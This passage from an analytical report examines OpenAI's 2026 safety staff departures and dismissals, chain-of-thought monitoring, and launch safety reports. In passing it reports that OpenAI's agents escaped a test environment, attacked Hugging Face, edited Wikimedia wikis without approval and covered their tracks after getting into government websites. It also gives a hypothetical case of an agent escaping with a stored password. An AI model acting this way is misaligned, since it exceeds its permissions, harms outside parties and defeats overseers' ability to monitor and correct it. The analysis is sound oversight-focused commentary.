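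The cancellation is only weak evidence that safety staff gained influence, as a calculation with rough numbers illustrates. An observer who is undecided about the merger might start out 50% confident that they gained influence. If she put the chance of such a cancellation at 80% if they had gained influence and 60% if they had lost it, the cancellation would raise her confidence to 57%. She would learn much more if OpenAI held back a model that worked well and would have sold well. If she put the chance of that at 30% with more influence and 5% with less, her confidence would rise from 50% to 86%.

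### The head of ethics

In August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* called her the latest in a string of safety leaders to go, but ethics and safety are different kinds of work. An ethics leader's exit matters more for questions like Hitzig's, about how a company should use a model that works as intended, than for the company's ability to test its models for dangerous behaviour, on which it has at most an indirect effect. Between February and August, OpenAI lost its head of ethics, a researcher who objected to its advertising plans and the team concerned with its mission.

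### The three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three people after an investigation. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and described a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

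A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their own account in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* described work that depended heavily on outsiders. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the organisation OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that people cannot monitor. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing" used in the title of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed.

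Korbak and Balesni both studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such monitoring had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models, and Korbak had been looking for the cause. With the dismissals, OpenAI lost two specialists in a problem that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly said was getting worse.

Each of the three gives a different account of what happened:

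- Korbak says the head of safety told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported.
- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
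- Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

All three deny giving The Information the material for a September article about security concerns over Astra. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

OpenAI replied that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it never dismisses people for raising concerns, according to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*. The company also said the three had broken "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Korbak and his colleagues dispute this, saying OpenAI was still working out its rules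 for the Hugging Face investigation while they were carrying it out.

OpenAI has good reasons to protect this kind of information. A rival could save months of work by learning about an unreleased design, and a hacker could use the details of how the agents broke out. Balesni's project also involved other AI companies, which makes careless sharing more damaging. Strict rules also benefit outside evaluators, since a company that cannot control its secrets will probably show evaluators less. OpenAI may also have a good reason not to publish its evidence, which could reveal the same secrets again.

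Some people suspect another motive because the three had also been outspoken. In September Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Wang warned about the speed of work on self-improving AI. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but happy to be allowed to say so. However, hundreds of their colleagues had signed a public letter about the same dangers. OpenAI could have punished many other people for such views, which gives its denial some support.

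OpenAI may still have applied its rules more strictly to these three than to staff who were less critical of the company. Some researchers at Google suspected similar treatment when Google enforced its two-week review rule against Timnit Gebru. Checking this would require knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. The company has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. The three also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

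METR's role in the dismissals is uncertain. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's first explanation included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and Korbak says he heard the same in person. A week later, OpenAI's reply to Forlini did not link the dismissals to METR. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI dismissed three people who had seriously broken its rules, punished ordinary safety work, or did some of each.

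### The effect on work with outside evaluators

The dismissals could make other staff more cautious even if OpenAI was right to make them. Suppose an outside evaluator asks for 100 documents. The rules clearly allow staff to share 60, clearly forbid 10 and are unclear about 30. Staff who expect their managers to forgive an honest mistake might share 90. After three unexplained dismissals, they might share only the 60, and the evaluator would get a third less material under the same rules. Some of the 30 withheld documents may have been secret, so the company would also gain some protection.

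An employee who shares a document with an outside evaluator risks being fired and gains nothing personally if the evaluator finds a fault. If she has $2.4 million of unvested equity and sees a 2% chance that sharing the document will get her fired, her expected loss is $48,000. California's SB 53 would probably not protect her, because it does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators like METR.

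Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help whichever account of the dismissals is true, by protecting real secrets and letting staff share the rest without fear. The group also worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access. In September Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so outsiders can at least check whether the company keeps that promise.

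The letter's recipients included OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group. If safety staff can bypass a research executive and appeal to these bodies, they keep some independence after the merger. A good test would be whether the committees examined the dismissals for themselves.

### Robinson's resignation

Robinson resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He explained his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces the long passages that TechCrunch quoted from the essay. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between his exit and the three dismissals.

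Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human error does not cause a disaster.

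Learning from use is valuable because people use chatbots in ways that no planner would foresee, and a company can learn from a small failure how to avoid a larger one. It works only while each failure is small enough to recover from. The attack on Hugging Face supports Robinson's concern, since it harmed a company that had not agreed to take part in any experiment.

Safety checks help most when they fail independently. Three checks that each catch 80% of errors would together miss only 0.8% (0.2³) if an error that got past one were no more likely to get past the others. If the same hurried people carry out all three, an error that gets past one will often get past the rest, and the share missed could approach 20%. After the merger, a single executive's deadline could weaken several checks at once, which is another reason to ask who controls them.

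Robinson considered whether he should have stayed and fought for change. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time even to consider big changes, and he concluded that companies needed stronger incentives from outside. In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit (leaving) over voice (pressing for change from within) because nobody had time for voice. He also disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, so the publicity was partly planned, but this does not affect whether his description is accurate. A week later, he repeated in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the culture at OpenAI was broken.

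### The launch safety reports

Robinson had been responsible for the safety reports behind 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Companies publish such a report with a new model to describe how they tested it and what risks they found. The person who leads the writing has to collect results from many teams, notice when a test has changed since the last model and decide how plainly to describe a bad result. A successor can copy the format immediately but may take much longer to learn which results to question.

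It is too early to tell whether the reports have become worse. Robinson left only two months ago, and twelve reports in three and a half years is about one every three and a half months. Even if OpenAI now launches models more often, staff probably began work on the next reports while he was still there.

A fair comparison would eventually check whether each report repeats the previous one's tests, whether outside evaluators describe their findings in their own words, and how many serious problems the company admits. A drop in that number could mislead. If earlier reports had averaged ten serious problems and the next listed six, the new model might be safer or the company less frank. The drop might also be chance, since random variation alone would produce six or fewer in about one report in eight. Telling these explanations apart would take several reports and preferably an outside test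 of the same models.

### Short tenure and the memory of past failures

After three and a half years, Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". This sounds like a sign that people leave OpenAI quickly, but most of it comes from growth. If a company's staff grows at a rate g each year and a fraction e leaves, the share of today's staff who have been there for at least t years is roughly

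((1 − e) / (1 + g))^t.

At Zeki Data's growth rate of 97% for OpenAI and the exit rate of 18%, under 5% of staff would have been there for at least 3.5 years. If nobody had ever left, the share would still be only 9%. At a company with the same exit rate that grew by 20% a year, it would be 26%. The estimate is rough, because the two rates cover different groups of staff and neither has been constant, but it shows that better retention alone would not have given OpenAI many long-serving staff.

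Growth also spreads experienced people thinly. Suppose five engineers investigate a serious incident at a company with 1,000 technical staff, which then grows and loses people at the rates above. Three years later, two or three of the five are still there on average, among about 7,600 people, and the chance that all five have left is under 2%. The chance that a randomly picked team of 20 includes one of them has fallen from about 10% to less than 1%. The company almost certainly still employs someone who remembers the incident, but that person probably isn't on a new team that makes a similar mistake.

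Written records solve part of this problem. In a hypothetical case, an agent finds an old password in a test environment and uses it to escape, so the company bans stored passwords in all test environments. Three years later, a new team finds that the ban slows its experiments. If the rule comes with an account of the incident, the team will probably keep it. If the only people who knew the reason have left, the team may reasonably conclude that the rule is pointless and remove it.

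People who investigate an incident also learn things that rarely get into a report, such as which warnings they dismissed, which solutions they tried and rejected, and which failures they narrowly avoided. OpenAI lost some of this knowledge in October when, less than three months after the incident, it dismissed two of the people who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. METR's audit may preserve part of it, if METR had enough access.

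A company can also hire people with safety experience from other industries. Robinson wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Such people would not know OpenAI's own history, but they would know how to run an organisation so that new staff learn from its past failures. Hiring them would address his complaint more directly than keeping every machine learning researcher a year longer.

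### OpenAI's new measures

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded to Robinson's essay by saying that the company would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. He said OpenAI was strengthening security in its research and test environments, working more with outside evaluators, improving real-time monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training, and training models to complete tasks responsibly. The News International reported a pause in training around the time Robinson left.

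These measures fit the failures of 2026 well, since better security and earlier monitoring are sensible responses to agents escaping from a test environment. They do less about Robinson's complaint that staff had no time to think. A pause could help with that if it lasts long enough and staff use it to examine safeguards rather than to prepare the next launch.

OpenAI also continued to recruit, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic and advertising several kinds of safety research post during 2026. New recruits can replace lost skills, but they start without knowledge of OpenAI's earlier incidents and may want to know why their predecessors left.

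OpenAI's review of what its agents had done gives some idea of what a safety failure costs the company. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity, at more than $500,000 a day. One day of the review cost more than the average midpoint salary in the company's advertisements for safety jobs, which was $385,000. Equity would add to the cost of a researcher, and nobody knows whether more researchers would have prevented the incidents. Still, if OpenAI can afford the review, it can afford to hire many more people to look for such problems beforehand.

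Robinson's wish for incentives from outside the company was only partly met. That week, executives from OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic could have more effect, because a regulator can demand documents that a company would rather not publish.

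### Departures and later failures

Only timing connects the departures described here with later safety failures. Heidecke's exit, the merger and the attack on Hugging Face all came in July, but OpenAI must have built most of its test systems and trained its agents before then. Some unauthorised activity also seems to have started too early for the merger to have caused it. Bot Mutiny reported that the Wikimedia Foundation believes OpenAI's agents edited its wikis without approval and sent traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

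On the day OpenAI announced the three dismissals, the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites. The loss of the three researchers cannot explain this, because the agents had done it before the report came out.

In some cases a failure contributed to a departure. Robinson cited the Hugging Face breach as one reason he thought OpenAI was the wrong place to build more powerful systems. The same incident led to the investigation in which Korbak worked with METR, and he says OpenAI dismissed him over that work. A third possibility is that departures and failures share a cause. For example, a rushed launch may both lead frustrated safety staff to resign and cause the model to fail.

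Coincidences are also likely in a year with so many exits. About 240 of the 339 days between 1 January and 5 December fall within two months after a departure or reorganisation in the table. An unrelated incident on a random day would therefore have about a 70% chance of falling in one of those periods.

Better evidence would be a specific task that stopped when someone left, such as a review that nobody else carried out, and a later failure that the task would probably have prevented. METR's audit could provide some of this for the Hugging Face incident if it establishes who was responsible for each safeguard and when that changed.
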